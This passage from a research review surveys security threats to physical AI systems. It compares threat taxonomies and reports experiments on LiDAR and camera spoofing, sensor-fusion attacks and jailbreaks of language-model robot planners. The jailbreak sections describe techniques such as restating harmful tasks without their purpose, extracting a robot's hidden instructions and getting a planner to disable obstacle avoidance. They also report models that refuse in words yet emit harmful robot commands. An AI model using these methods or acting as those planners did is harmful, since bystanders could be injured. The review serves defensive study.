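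Li and colleagues argue that each added capability brings new weaknesses, and that errors in an inner layer spread outwards. A misclassified object can lead to flawed reasoning, an unsafe plan and then a dangerous movement. The layers help a designer rule out irrelevant attacks (a door lock has no route planning to corrupt), but they are less helpful with the sign. The version with stickers clearly belongs under perception, where the listed dangers include traffic sign errors. The version that the robot reads correctly is a prompt injection, which has no separate row in the summary table of attacks. The nearest rows are faulty reasoning under cognition and unsafe goals under planning. A reader could easily put every attack involving a sign under perception and spend the budget on better image recognition.

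*From bits to atoms*, a survey from October 2026, shows how natural that choice is. It follows a loop of sensing, planning and acting, describes perception as the first security boundary, and puts attacks on road-sign recognition there. That placement is right for stickers that make a model misread a stop sign, but it would be wrong for the sign at the gate.

*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) follows a similar loop of perception, decision and execution. The monograph is more than 300 pages long but covers the security of physical agents in one subsection, so it only outlines the threats. It classifies altered traffic signs as attacks on perception, and instructions in the robot's surroundings, documents, messages or tool replies as prompt injection. Backdoors and compromised suppliers share a separate heading, and the subsection ends with attacks outside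 the learned models, such as forged remote commands.

The Shanghai team's survey is most useful for explaining what happens after an attacker gets in. A manipulated observation can change the agent's goal. The agent then makes a plausible plan for the new goal, and a controller that is working correctly carries it out. A residual alarm would miss this, as it missed the changed goal in the warehouse. But the survey groups signs with messages and tool replies, which obscures a difference in access, since an attacker has to be physically present to use a sign but can manipulate messages and tool replies from abroad.

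Sorting threats by the robot's final movement would be even worse, because an attack can succeed without any visibly dangerous movement. A different survey with the same main title, *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026), gives the example of a robot that obeys its force and speed limits but carries a cup to a destination the attacker chose. The delivery robot also drives carefully, but to the wrong door.

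### Lists for practitioners

Security teams often work from shorter lists rather than academic surveys. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit best known for its lists of common weaknesses in web applications, published a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* with the help of more than 100 experts. Its ten categories include tool misuse, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, rogue agents, and agent goal hijack, which would cover the sign.

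The OWASP list was written with software in mind. The launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), illustrates goal hijack with hidden prompts that made office assistants leak data, and its other named examples are also software cases. Some categories could extend to machines. For instance, "Cascading failures" covers false signals that spread through automated pipelines, and factories have many such pipelines. None of the ten category names refers to physical harm, so a team that runs delivery robots could use the list for the software agent that assigns the work, but would need something else to cover braking distances and bystander safety.

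ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US nonprofit MITRE, sorts them by the attacker's goal at each stage (the tactic) and the method used to achieve it (the technique). The July 2026 version has 16 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact (MITRE, 2026). The sign fits the indirect form of "LLM Prompt Injection", and the stickers fit the techniques for crafting adversarial data. Such a catalogue encourages defenders to consider the whole operation, including how the thief learned that the robot obeys signs.

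ATLAS also grades each technique by maturity, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind its use. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, and "demonstrated" and "realized" are stronger grades. MITRE grades indirect prompt injection as demonstrated and direct prompt injection as realized. Since the grades apply to AI systems in general, a technique can have a high grade even if no one has tried it on a robot.

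ATLAS covers physical access better than physical effects. Its tactic for gaining access to a model includes access to the physical environment where the data are collected, so it covers an attacker who uses a printed sign. Its technique for harm outside the AI system has five subtypes: financial harm, reputational harm, societal harm, user harm and theft of AI intellectual property. An injured user could go under user harm, but a pedestrian hit by the robot would have to go under societal harm, for which MITRE's example is children's exposure to vulgar content.

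The gap partly reflects where the new entries come from. MITRE and the security company Zenity added techniques for AI agents in September 2025. MITRE (2026) then reported seven more in a study of the software agent OpenClaw, where the entry points for attacks included web search results, messages and third-party skills.

The table shows where each scheme puts the sign at the gate.

| Scheme | Place for the sign | What this makes clear | What it obscures |
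| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hatami and colleagues | Agent-environment surface, indirect prompt injection | The attacker needs no access to the robot | The path from reading to movement |
| Liu, Guo and colleagues | Physical semantic environment | The camera worked, but the text gained too much authority | Who may legitimately change the goal |
| Li and colleagues | Cognition or planning, with no exact row | Errors spread to outer layers | Whether the robot misread the sign or obeyed it |
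| Shanghai team | Prompt injection, between perception and execution | A working controller can carry out a bad goal | How much access the attacker needs |
| OWASP | Agent goal hijack | The robot is pursuing someone else's goal | The sign and the physical result |
| MITRE | Indirect prompt injection | The stages of the attacker's operation | Physical harm as a separate kind of harm |

The scheme of Liu, Guo and colleagues is the most informative for choosing a defence against the sign, because it most explicitly separates a correct reading from a corrupted one. A designer can combine it with another scheme, since the entry point and the affected layer are different facts about the same attack.

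### Threat ratings

Hatami and colleagues go further than most surveys and rate nine threats, three on each surface. These are the core ratings:

| Surface | Threat | Attacker capability | Likelihood | Impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User-agent | Prompt injection | Low knowledge | High | Severe |
| User-agent | Social engineering | Medium | Elevated | Significant |
| User-agent | Confused deputy (the agent misuses its own permissions for an attacker) | System-specific | High | Critical |
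| Agent-agent | Exploiting trust between agents | Low | Medium to high | High |
| Agent-agent | Identity spoofing | Low to moderate | High | High |
| Agent-agent | Collusion | High | Low to medium | High |
| Agent-environment | Indirect prompt injection | Low | High | High |
| Agent-environment | Sensor attack | Medium | Medium | Critical |
| Agent-environment | Malicious tool | Medium | High | High |

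The main contrast is between prompt injection, rated highly likely because almost anyone can attempt it, and sensor attacks, rated harder to carry out but potentially critical for safety. These ratings are a reasonable guess, since writing a malicious prompt is easier than building a transmitter that imitates satellite signals, and false sensor data can reach a controller without passing through a model that might reject it.

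The ratings are still judgements about the literature, not counts of incidents or measurements of risk. Most cells cite at least one paper, but a paper showing that an attack works doesn't show how often attackers use it. The high likelihood rating for indirect prompt injection is supported by a single citation, which the survey's text also uses as an example of an agent being made to destroy a database. That work may be a good source on software agents, but it provides little evidence about delivery robots.

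Rating likelihood for cyber-physical systems in general is also a problem, because SENTINEL defines likelihood as depending on the attacker's motivation, the system's value and how exposed it is. A robot on a public pavement and a robot in a locked warehouse therefore need different ratings, even if they run the same model. A designer can use the table as a list of threats to consider, but has to rate their likelihood again for the actual site.

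The categories are also broad. "Sensor attack" includes both shining a laser at a scanner and covert attacks, which require far more knowledge and access. The medium capability rating cites work on covert attacks, but putting stickers on a sign takes much less skill, so a single rating for all of these is bound to be wrong for some.

The impact ratings are also hard to compare, because they are "significant", "high", "severe" and "critical", and the tables do not show whether severe is worse than critical. Eight of the nine threats have a high detection difficulty, so that rating does little to help a designer choose between them. Turning the words into numbers and multiplying likelihood by impact would not give a reliable risk score.

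### How surveys can mislead

Careful surveys can mislead too, because they list results side by side that measure different things. Attack success rate is the worst example. One experimenter may count a success when a model agrees to a harmful request, another when it writes a harmful plan, and a third when a robot carries out the plan. Liu, Guo and colleagues point out that many attacks that succeed in text fail physically, because the robot lacks a skill, can't reach the object or stops to avoid a collision. Counting every failure to refuse as a successful physical attack therefore exaggerates the risk.

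They recommend separate attack success rates for planning and execution. Suppose the sign appears in 100 trial deliveries, the robot's plan changes to the side entrance in 80, and the parcel arrives there in 30. The attack success rate is then 80 per cent for planning and 30 per cent for execution. A survey that quotes either figure without defining it could make the same robot look very vulnerable or fairly safe.

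The lower figure is also easy to misread. If the robot completes only 35 of 100 ordinary deliveries, an attack that succeeds 30 times is succeeding almost as often as the robot's abilities allow. The robot's clumsiness protects the customer, and that protection will disappear when the manufacturer improves the robot. This is why Liu, Guo and colleagues also want experimenters to report how often the robot succeeds without an attack.

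Simulation causes a similar confusion. Researchers can repeat a simulated test thousands of times and check the final state exactly, but simulators often idealise vision, physics, communication delays and emergency stops. Liu, Guo and colleagues report that a large share of the attacks they collected were tested mainly in simulation. They list one attack's test setting as "Simulation / physically realizable", which does not make clear whether anyone tried it on a real machine.

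The word "physical" can be ambiguous. In their table of attacks on visual perception, Li and colleagues label 14 attacks as physical, meaning that the attacker manipulates signals in the real world, such as a road sign or a light. For four of these, the only data listed is a driving simulator or a game engine. Another four have real-world data. Most of the rest list collections of recorded images, but the table may understate the evidence for these attacks. For example, it lists only two image datasets for a 2018 attack on road signs by Eykholt and colleagues, who also tested altered signs from different viewpoints and under different conditions. Finding out whether an attack works on the street therefore requires checking the original paper.

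Surveys also apply findings about digital agents to machines. Li and colleagues include work on vision, language and multimodal models that they judge relevant to robots, which is partly how they reach 500 papers. The Shanghai team cites tests of persistent software agents in its discussion of physical ones. This can be reasonable, because a model that follows instructions on a web page may also follow them on a sign, mistaking content for a command in both cases. The web page result is some evidence of that. It is weaker evidence that a robot would read the sign at dusk from ten metres away, and no evidence that it could carry out the instruction.

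Liu, Guo and colleagues handle this better than most by marking how closely each work relates to their subject. Of their 58 attack records, 50 directly concern large AI models in a physical control loop, compared with 36 of their 61 defence records. Another 22 defence records come from neighbouring fields such as autonomous driving. The evidence that defences work on these agents is therefore less direct than the evidence that attacks do.

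Half of the survey's 58 attack records involve sensors and perception, 10 involve meaningful content in the scene, and only 2 involve memory, retrieved documents and other background context. According to the survey, these counts measure research attention rather than danger, and that attention depends partly on what is easy to test. An image attack needs a dataset and some computing time, whereas an attack on a robot's memory may need a robot that has been working for weeks.

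The counts also overlap because one paper can belong to several classes. CHAI, an attack that uses physical prompts in the scene, counts under both scene content and sensors, so the sensor total includes work in which the camera may have worked correctly. Designers will probably find the gaps between attacks and defences more useful than the totals. There are 5 records of direct attacks on the execution of movements and 18 of defences. For scene content, the class that contains the sign at the gate, there are 10 records of attacks and 5 of defences.

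## Experiments on sensors and learned perception

Some attacks on sensors and perception corrupt the signal that reaches the sensor, as GPS spoofing does. Others leave the signal intact and exploit how a trained model interprets it, as the stickers on the delivery robot's sign do.

The raw data usually show whether an attack corrupted the sensor's measurements or fooled the model that interprets them. When a laser hides a person from a robot's scanner, the person is missing from the measurements, and better software can't recover the person from that scan. Stickers on a stop sign leave the recorded image accurate, but a trained model may misread it. Engineers knew about corrupted signals long before perception relied on machine learning, while the sticker attack became possible only when trained models were used to interpret images.

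### Lasers against LiDAR

Many self-driving cars and warehouse robots use LiDAR, a scanner that measures distance by timing laser pulses. If a pulse returns after time t, the object that reflected it is at distance

d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light and the division by two accounts for the trip out and back. An error of 100 nanoseconds moves the object by 15 metres. An attacker can point a stronger laser at the scanner and overwrite the genuine returns, either to inject an object that isn't there or to remove one that is. Removal is more demanding, because the object has to stay hidden until the vehicle can no longer stop. An injected wall may cause hard braking within a few frames.

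LiDAR spoofing experiments before 2025 did not reproduce the distances and speeds of real traffic. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), list eight earlier physical tests. None worked from more than 15 metres away, and the highest speed was 5 kilometres per hour. They then attacked a car approaching at up to 60 kilometres per hour, starting from 110 metres away. At that distance, an aiming error of one degree misses by almost 2 metres.

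A human drove the car, which had a LiDAR on its roof, along a flat, straight private road. A pedestrian stood beside the lane, 10 metres from the attack device. The table shows how often the object detector missed the pedestrian. The attack figures come from the runs at 60 kilometres per hour, while the figures without an attack are not broken down by speed.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attack | Hesai AT128, no attack | Hesai AT128, attack |
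| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

A car needs about 20 metres to brake from that speed, plus the distance it covers before the brakes engage. For the Horizon, the detector always found the pedestrian between 20 and 30 metres when there was no attack, and almost never did during an attack.

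The AT128 is harder to attack because it has pulse fingerprinting, which helps a scanner recognise its own reflections. Sato and colleagues report a 50 per cent success rate against it at 20 to 30 metres, the distance that determines whether the car can stop. But the detector missed the pedestrian 51 per cent of the time with no attack, so the attack had no visible effect at that distance. It did work from farther away. In a stationary test on another scanner with fingerprinting, it hid a car 12 metres away 98 per cent of the time for 15 seconds.

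Those runs tested only the detector, since a human was driving. In a separate experiment, the open-source driving program Autoware controlled a small development vehicle. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock car the size of an SUV. Under attack, it drove into the mock car at no more than 5 kilometres per hour. An injected fake wall made the vehicle stop from 15 kilometres per hour and remain stopped for as long as the attack lasted.

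This vehicle used an older type of LiDAR and detected objects by grouping nearby laser points with a fixed rule, so the crash did not depend on a weakness in a trained model. Sato and colleagues think a high-speed crash is very likely feasible, but they infer this from the two experiments together because their test site was too small for the software to drive fast.

A vehicle can also use LiDAR to work out where it is, by matching each scan to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) attacked this process on real ground vehicles and reports position errors of more than 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, with all three of the popular matching algorithms it tested. LiDAR spoofing often fails on city streets and indoors, where there are more distinctive features to match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) raised the success rate in such places by changing the injected pattern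 over time. It also detected the attack by comparing the LiDAR's position estimate with readings from motion sensors that most vehicles already carry.

An attacker may be able to fool LiDAR with a mirror instead of a laser. LiDAR software calculates positions as if light always travelled in a straight line, so if a mirror 10 metres ahead deflects the beam to a wall 5 metres to the side, the wall appears to be 15 metres ahead. A mirror at another angle can hide a real object. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) confirmed both effects in controlled physical experiments with flat mirrors, and showed that they could disrupt Autoware's object detection and trigger hazardous driving. Although the attacker transmits nothing, this is still a signal attack because the false distance is already in the raw data.

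### Interference with cameras

Cameras can be attacked with sound, light and radio waves. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a "systematization of knowledge" covering 121 papers on cars, drones and ground robots, describes how sound can shake a camera's stabiliser and blur the picture. A laser can distort the image so that software misreads a traffic light. Projected light can give a drone's downward-facing camera false stationary features to follow, which makes the drone drift, especially indoors or at low altitude.

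Electromagnetic attacks on cameras work because circuits between the image sensor and its processor can act as unintended antennas. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) used this to add coloured bands to camera images, which made several object detectors less accurate. Earlier experiments had found that a camera's built-in processing, which cleans up ordinary noise, does not remove this kind of interference.

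How well these attacks work depends on the conditions. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) notes that the effect varies with the system's configuration and the attack's parameters. Zhang and colleagues add that sound and electromagnetic attacks need a source close to the sensor and precisely aligned with it, and that shielding, mounting and background noise can weaken them. Some experiments avoid these difficulties by adding the interference in software, as *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) does in its attack on object trackers. This shows how a tracker handles corrupted images, but not whether an attacker could produce them in a moving car.

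### Altered signs, patches and projections

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A trained classifier misread it in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames taken from a moving car. The classifier was a research model that only had to name the sign, not find it in a street scene or control a car.

Commercial systems have generally been harder to fool than research models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published sign attacks on commercial systems. Some attacks worked reliably against certain functions, but they did not generalise, and the overall success rate was much lower than expected. Success rates from research models are therefore a poor guide to how commercial systems will perform. Even so, an attacker who knows which commercial system is vulnerable can target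 that one.

One likely reason is that these systems remember signs. Once the system has recognised a sign, it can keep the result until the car has passed it, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign must fool the system during the whole approach. Suppose the sign is in view for 50 frames and the attack works in 95 per cent of them. If the frames were independent, the chance of hiding the sign every time would be

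0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

or 8 per cent. The same memory helps an attacker who wants to create a false sign. A fake that fools the system in only 5 per cent of frames has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50. Real frames are not independent, because stickers tend to work from some angles and fail from others, and a cautious system would want to see a sign several times before accepting it. Even so, the example shows why one success rate per frame can mean opposite things for two attacks.

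An attacker with a projector can briefly cast a false image, or phantom, onto a road, a wall or another vehicle, then switch it off and leave nothing at the scene for an investigator to find. Zhang and colleagues describe SLAP, an attack on sign recognition that projects in short bursts to get past anomaly detectors. If the car stores the signs it detects, it can keep relying on the false one after the projection ends.

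### From a wrong detection to a wrong action

A conventional self-driving car processes its detector's output in several steps before acting on it. A tracker links detections from one frame to the next, a predictor estimates where each object is going, and a planner chooses a path. If the detector misses a pedestrian for one frame, the tracker still keeps an estimate of their position. A falsely detected parked car may not be in the vehicle's way, and a map may contain the stop sign that the camera missed.

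*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues found that attacks could make a detector fail more than 70 per cent of the time and still have no effect on a complete driving system. But the paper also describes an experiment in which patches on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver would have had time to react.

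Zhang and colleagues trace how each kind of error would have to pass through the system to cause harm. A phantom object generally has to appear close to a car to make it brake hard, but LiDAR spoofing is hardest at close range, where a real object would return many points for an attacker to imitate. To mislead the predictor, an attacker has to sustain the deception across frames, and in one experiment, corrupting six consecutive frames was much harder than corrupting one.

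Ordinary engineering choices can also block an attack by accident. Researchers had attacked a neural predictor that Apollo, an open-source driving program from the Chinese company Baidu, uses only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. In one experiment, objects placed around a parked car made other software expect the car to pull out. The same attack would probably fail against Apollo, because Apollo may make no prediction for an object that is barely moving.

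Ma and colleagues argue the opposite, that small perception errors grow as they pass through the loop. Zhang and colleagues also found some support for this. In recorded driving data, they changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and discarded the car's history, so the predictor had no history to use. In another test, an error of less than a metre in the vehicle's own position made the software predict that another car would accelerate towards it.

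Zhang and colleagues inserted these errors directly into the software, so the tests show what a successful attack would do, but not whether the attack is practical. They still help to settle the disagreement. Tracking absorbs brief and inconsistent errors, as intended, but it can magnify an error that stays consistent long enough to look real, and attackers will try to produce that kind of error.

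Newer driving systems may have fewer of these buffers. An end-to-end system uses one trained network to turn camera images into driving decisions, and may have no separate tracker to reject a bad detection. Zhang and colleagues leave such systems out of their analysis. *AD²* (2026) tested them in CARLA, a driving simulator, where a system's mistakes affected what it saw next. Disturbing only some of the camera frames made the driving significantly worse.

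*Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a more ambitious attack, in which a car drives ahead of the victim and displays changing patches. The attacker's system monitors how the victim responds and adjusts the patch accordingly. In the CARLA simulator, the attack led the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes, while both cars obeyed the traffic rules. The researchers also tried it on a small physical model car. Patches work more easily in a simulator than on real roads, but this attack keeps causing new detection errors, so it avoids the usual objection that the effect of a single error fades.

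### Attacking several sensors together

Sensor fusion combines data from cameras, LiDAR and sometimes radar, so that one sensor can correct another. How much it helps depends on how the system resolves disagreements between them. Suppose an attack makes the LiDAR miss a pedestrian 96 per cent of the time, the unattacked camera misses them 5 per cent of the time, and the misses are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor detects the pedestrian, the attack succeeds about 5 per cent of the time (0.96 × 0.05). If the car brakes only when both sensors do, the attack succeeds more than 96 per cent of the time.

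Under the cautious rule, a phantom in just one sensor will stop the car. No simple rule protects equally well against hidden people and false obstacles. Many systems use a trained network to weigh the sensors' data. Zhang and colleagues cite an attack that corrupted only the LiDAR but shaped the false data so that it dominated the combined result.

Few experiments have attacked systems with sensor fusion. Of the 59 attacks on detection or localisation that Zhang and colleagues examined, only 4 targeted such a system. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviews 48 studies published between 2019 and 2025 and reports a similar imbalance, with most studies attacking one sensor at a time and little testing in the real world. Many published success rates therefore apply to cars with less equipment than those on the road.

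Attacking two sensors at once can defeat fusion, at least in software. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted matching false objects into the camera images and LiDAR data of 400 recorded street scenes, 20 to 40 metres ahead of the car. The detector reported the phantom in 342 scenes (85.5 per cent). Phantom cars were slightly more convincing than phantom pedestrians.

That figure is easy to overrate. Khan and Hasan took the false objects from other scenes in the same collection, so a detector that reported a pedestrian was correctly interpreting the data it received. They did not build the projector or the laser. On a real road, the attacker would have to align both false signals in space and deliver them within about a tenth of a second of each other while the car was moving. The experiment shows that fusion offers no protection when the sensors' false data agree. Liu and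 colleagues found a similar result for power-grid meters, where false readings go undetected if they are consistent.

A physical object avoids the timing problem because all the sensors measure the same object. Researchers had already built objects that both a camera and a LiDAR failed to detect. *Agent-OBJ* (November 2026) extends the idea with a single plausible 3D shape that degrades both camera-only detectors and detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR. Delaying the data from one sensor can also make fusion fail. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the LiDAR data by one second, a widely used fusion model missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead, although the data from both sensors were genuine.

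### Roads and workplaces

Anyone can stand beside a public road, so access is less of an obstacle to an attacker than equipment and aim. The laser system that worked against a car moving at 60 kilometres per hour was costly and needed a clear view of the LiDAR, whose height the researchers already knew. It tracked the car only from side to side, so a bump or a hill could spoil the aim. Stickers and mirrors are cheap and work without the attacker present.

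Light and viewing angle matter more for cameras. Sunlight weakens an infrared projection, and Zhang and colleagues list darkness as a condition for one projector attack. A printed patch can't adapt as a car approaches, so its designer has to optimise it in advance for many distances and angles. This makes patches more reliable, although success against one commercial system did not generalise to others in the 2024 test. The changing patches in *Beyond Crash* would overcome a printed patch's inability to adapt, but they require a conspicuous vehicle driving in front of the victim.

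Repeatability is harder to judge. Sato and colleagues recorded four passes at each of six speeds, which is good evidence about one pedestrian on one flat road. More frames from the same passes would add little about bends, rain or crowds. They did not attack a commercial robotaxi, which may have its own defences. They warned companies before publishing. A low average success rate is not very reassuring, because an attacker can pick the best place for the attack and the most vulnerable model.

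Most of these experiments concern road vehicles, and in a workplace some attacks would be harder and others easier. A warehouse has fences and badges, so the most likely attacker is an employee, a contractor or a visitor. Robots there move slowly and can stop in a short distance, so an attacker has to hide a person from the robot's sensors at close range, where laser attacks work worst. But the lighting is steady, and a robot that passes the same shelf every few minutes sees it from nearly the same angle each time. Someone who works there could put up a patch or a mirror, watch how the robot responds, and adjust the patch or mirror before the next pass.

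## Experiments on language-model planners: harmful requests and text in the scene

An attacker who puts up a patch or a mirror in the warehouse interferes with what the robot perceives. If a language model plans the robot's work, the attacker can instead use ordinary words, either by speaking to the robot or by putting text where its camera will see it. Researchers have tested both methods since 2024. Many of their results are for models that are now old, but some tests from 2026 use recent ones.

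### From a request to robot commands

A planner like the warehouse robot's is often a vision-language model, which takes text and images as input. It writes a plan from a worker's request, a camera image and standing instructions from the robot's developer, which describe the robot's job and list the commands the robot can carry out. In *VoLo* (2026), a system for handling objects, the plan is an ordered list of small goals. In *TrySee* (2026), the model outputs a description of the next step, a sequence of actions chosen from a fixed toolbox and the goal those actions should achieve.

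The model writes its plan one word (strictly, one word fragment) at a time. If d stands for the developer's instructions, u for the user's request, I for the image and w₁, w₂ and so on for the words of the plan, then

P(plan) = P(w₁ | d, u, I) × P(w₂ | d, u, I, w₁) × P(w₃ | d, u, I, w₁, w₂) × …

Each factor is the probability of the next word, given everything to the right of the bar. A notice taped to a shelf is part of the image I, so its words can shift these probabilities just as the worker's request can. Developers label the source of each piece of text and train models to give more weight to instructions from the developer and the user than to text in an image. But the model learns this ranking only from examples, and no separate software enforces it.

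Databases once had a similar weakness. Engineers fixed it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs data as a command. That fix is hard to copy for planners, which are useful partly because they read their surroundings.

### Attackers who speak to the robot

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, tested three systems that give an attacker different levels of access. Dolphins is an open driving model from NVIDIA, so an attacker can inspect all of it, including its trained weights. The Jackal is a small wheeled vehicle with a GPT-4o planner. The attacker knew the planner's instructions and list of commands but could not change the sensors or the lower-level control software. The Go2 is a commercial robot dog from Unitree that passes voice commands to GPT-3.5, and users cannot see its inner workings.

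For each system, the researchers chose seven harmful tasks, such as driving into pedestrians on a crossing or blocking a fire exit, and made five attempts at each. They compared plain requests with several kinds of attack, including PAIR, which automatically writes jailbreaks for chatbots using language models. RoboPAIR is their version of PAIR for robots.

| System | Plain request | PAIR | Movements described without their purpose | RoboPAIR |
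| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolphins | 5 of 35 | 9 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Jackal, GPT-4o | 1 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Go2, GPT-3.5 | 3 of 35 | 17 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

RoboPAIR's perfect scores are less precise than they look. An attack with a true success rate of 92 per cent would still succeed 35 times in a row about one time in 20 (0.92³⁵ ≈ 0.05), and repeated attempts at the same task aren't really independent. The criterion for success also varied, since Dolphins only had to write a dangerous driving plan, whereas the Go2 had to make the movement.

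Each attempt could involve up to ten drafts of the request. For the Go2 robot dog, the researchers wrote these drafts away from the robot, using OpenAI's models and the Go2's hidden instructions, which they had got the robot to reveal. The robot received only the finished request, so there was no series of refusals for a defender to notice.

The attack that described movements without their purpose is the most worrying because it took almost no skill. After the robot refused a harmful request, the researchers repeated the request without the details that made it harmful. The robot nearly always complied, although the original request was still in its memory. Robey and colleagues point out that whether a command to walk forward is harmful depends on whether somebody is in the way.

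The Go2 also had a more traditional design flaw. Its language model had access to a command that turned off obstacle avoidance, and the researchers got the model to use it. The robot would then walk into whatever was in front of it. Security engineers have long advised against giving a component more permissions than it needs, and following that advice would have kept this command away from the model.

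### Why the commands have to work

A jailbreak does physical harm only if the robot can execute the resulting plan. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) calls this requirement policy executability. A plan to drop a bin on someone may fail because it uses a command the robot doesn't have, releases the bin before picking it up, or requires the arm to reach farther than it can.

Attacks written for chatbots often fail for this reason. In *BadRobot*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried 100 of them on a robot planner. With GPT-4-turbo as the model, plain harmful requests produced harmful actions 25 per cent of the time, and all five types of chatbot jailbreak did so less often. The model might accept the malicious instructions but stop acting as a robot's planner, replying with conversation instead of commands. PAIR had a related problem in Robey's experiments, where it often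 led the model to invent commands.

RoboPAIR checks that the robot has the commands in the model's answer. POEX, a 2024 attack by Lu and colleagues, also tests whether the steps make sense together. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), Lu and colleagues found that many jailbreaks produce plans that look harmful but lead to no harmful action, because they contain invented commands, logical errors or movements the robot can't make.

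Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, used a stricter measure that accounts for such failures. They gave a GPT-4o planner 300 dangerous household instructions in a simulated home and counted an attack as successful only if the harm had happened in the simulator by the end. With no defence, RoboPAIR succeeded 50 per cent of the time and POEX 53 per cent. RoboPAIR had succeeded every time against Robey's Jackal, which also used GPT-4o. The tasks were different, so the stricter measure may not explain the whole gap, but the lower rate is a good reason not to quote the 100 per cent figure as the chance of physical harm.

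### Refusing in words but not in action

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues built a planner that responds to each request with a reply to the user and a list of commands for the robot. They found that the two can contradict each other. When asked to attack a person with a knife, GPT-3.5 apologized in the reply but listed a command to move the knife to the person, so the user would hear a refusal while the arm began to move.

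One of the three BadRobot attacks exploits this mismatch. It raised GPT-4o's rate of harmful actions from 24 per cent for plain requests to 54 per cent. Of the other two, one gives the model a fictional role and the other rewords the request in harmless terms. The researchers also tested all three by voice on real robot arms controlled by GPT-4-turbo. The arms carried out the harmful command in 69 per cent of trials, compared with 23 per cent for plain requests. Each attack had only 35 trials, and the 69 per cent is an average across all three, so it doesn't show how much the mismatch contributed.

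Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to safety training, which covers far more ordinary language than code. This is plausible, but their experiments measured the mismatch and did not test its cause. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since put a lot of work into safety training, so the mismatch could have disappeared.

The problem was still present in October 2026. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) gave seven recent models the same five dangerous tasks and varied only the form in which the models had to respond. One task was to stab a baby doll. The others sounded ordinary but were hazardous because of the objects involved, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or a lithium power bank in water. The requests used little or no trickery.

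| What the model had to produce | Share refused |
| --- | --- |
| Written instructions for a person | 73% |
| A written plan, after being told it controls a robot | 84% |
| A program for a simulated robot | 25% |
| Gripper positions for a simulated robot | 19% |
| Joint angles for a simulated robot | 19% |
| Gripper positions for a real robot (six of the models) | 18% |
| Joint angles for a real robot (three of the models) | 41% |

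GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none in its trials on the real robot. These percentages measure refusals, so they don't show how often the robot completed the task when the model didn't refuse.

To test whether the models were failing to recognise objects through the camera, Sun and colleagues gave them a list of what was on the table. The refusal rate in simulation stayed at 18 per cent. With the same list, models refused to put the power bank in water 68 times out of 70 when asked only for a written plan, but never when they controlled the arm. Failure to recognise objects still explains many of the real-world failures, however. GPT-6 Sol, for instance, never identified the doll as a doll.

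In other trials, the model identified the objects but didn't account for the consequences. In 21 of 22 trials with gripper control, Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on containers of bleach and ammonia, which give off toxic gas when mixed. It tried to pour them together in 18 of those 21. The models never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire in the 174 trials in which they agreed to heat the can, although the same models raised these dangers in text.

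The study has only five tasks, each with one wording, so its percentages are a poor estimate of how often robots in general would refuse. The doll task is also a debatable example, since stabbing a doll hurts nobody. Both Claude models agreed to every written request from a user to do it, though when models controlled the robot, they refused it more often than most of the other tasks. Still, every model refused less when it controlled the robot, and for most models the results on the real robot were close to those in simulation. A model's refusal in chat is therefore weak evidence that it will refuse when controlling a robot arm.

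Some benchmarks can't detect this gap. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) showed models a scene and a request and allowed them to answer only "okay" or "deny". Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model Google built for robots, refused 88 per cent of plain harmful requests, GPT 5.4 Mini refused 96 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 98 per cent.

The older attacks still worked on the Gemini model, but their success varied widely across six collections of scenes. RoboPAIR got an "okay" in 17 to 81 per cent of cases, and BadRobot's harmless-sounding rewording did so in 29 to 99 per cent. The attack that exploits the mismatch between words and actions reached 30 per cent at most. That low figure is weak evidence that the mismatch has gone, because the model never had to produce actions.

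Rewording requests to sound harmless was also the strongest attack in this test but the weakest in Wang's, where it caused harm 32 per cent of the time. One likely reason is that such requests are easy for a planner to accept, but it may then carry them out without causing harm.

### Attackers who change the surroundings

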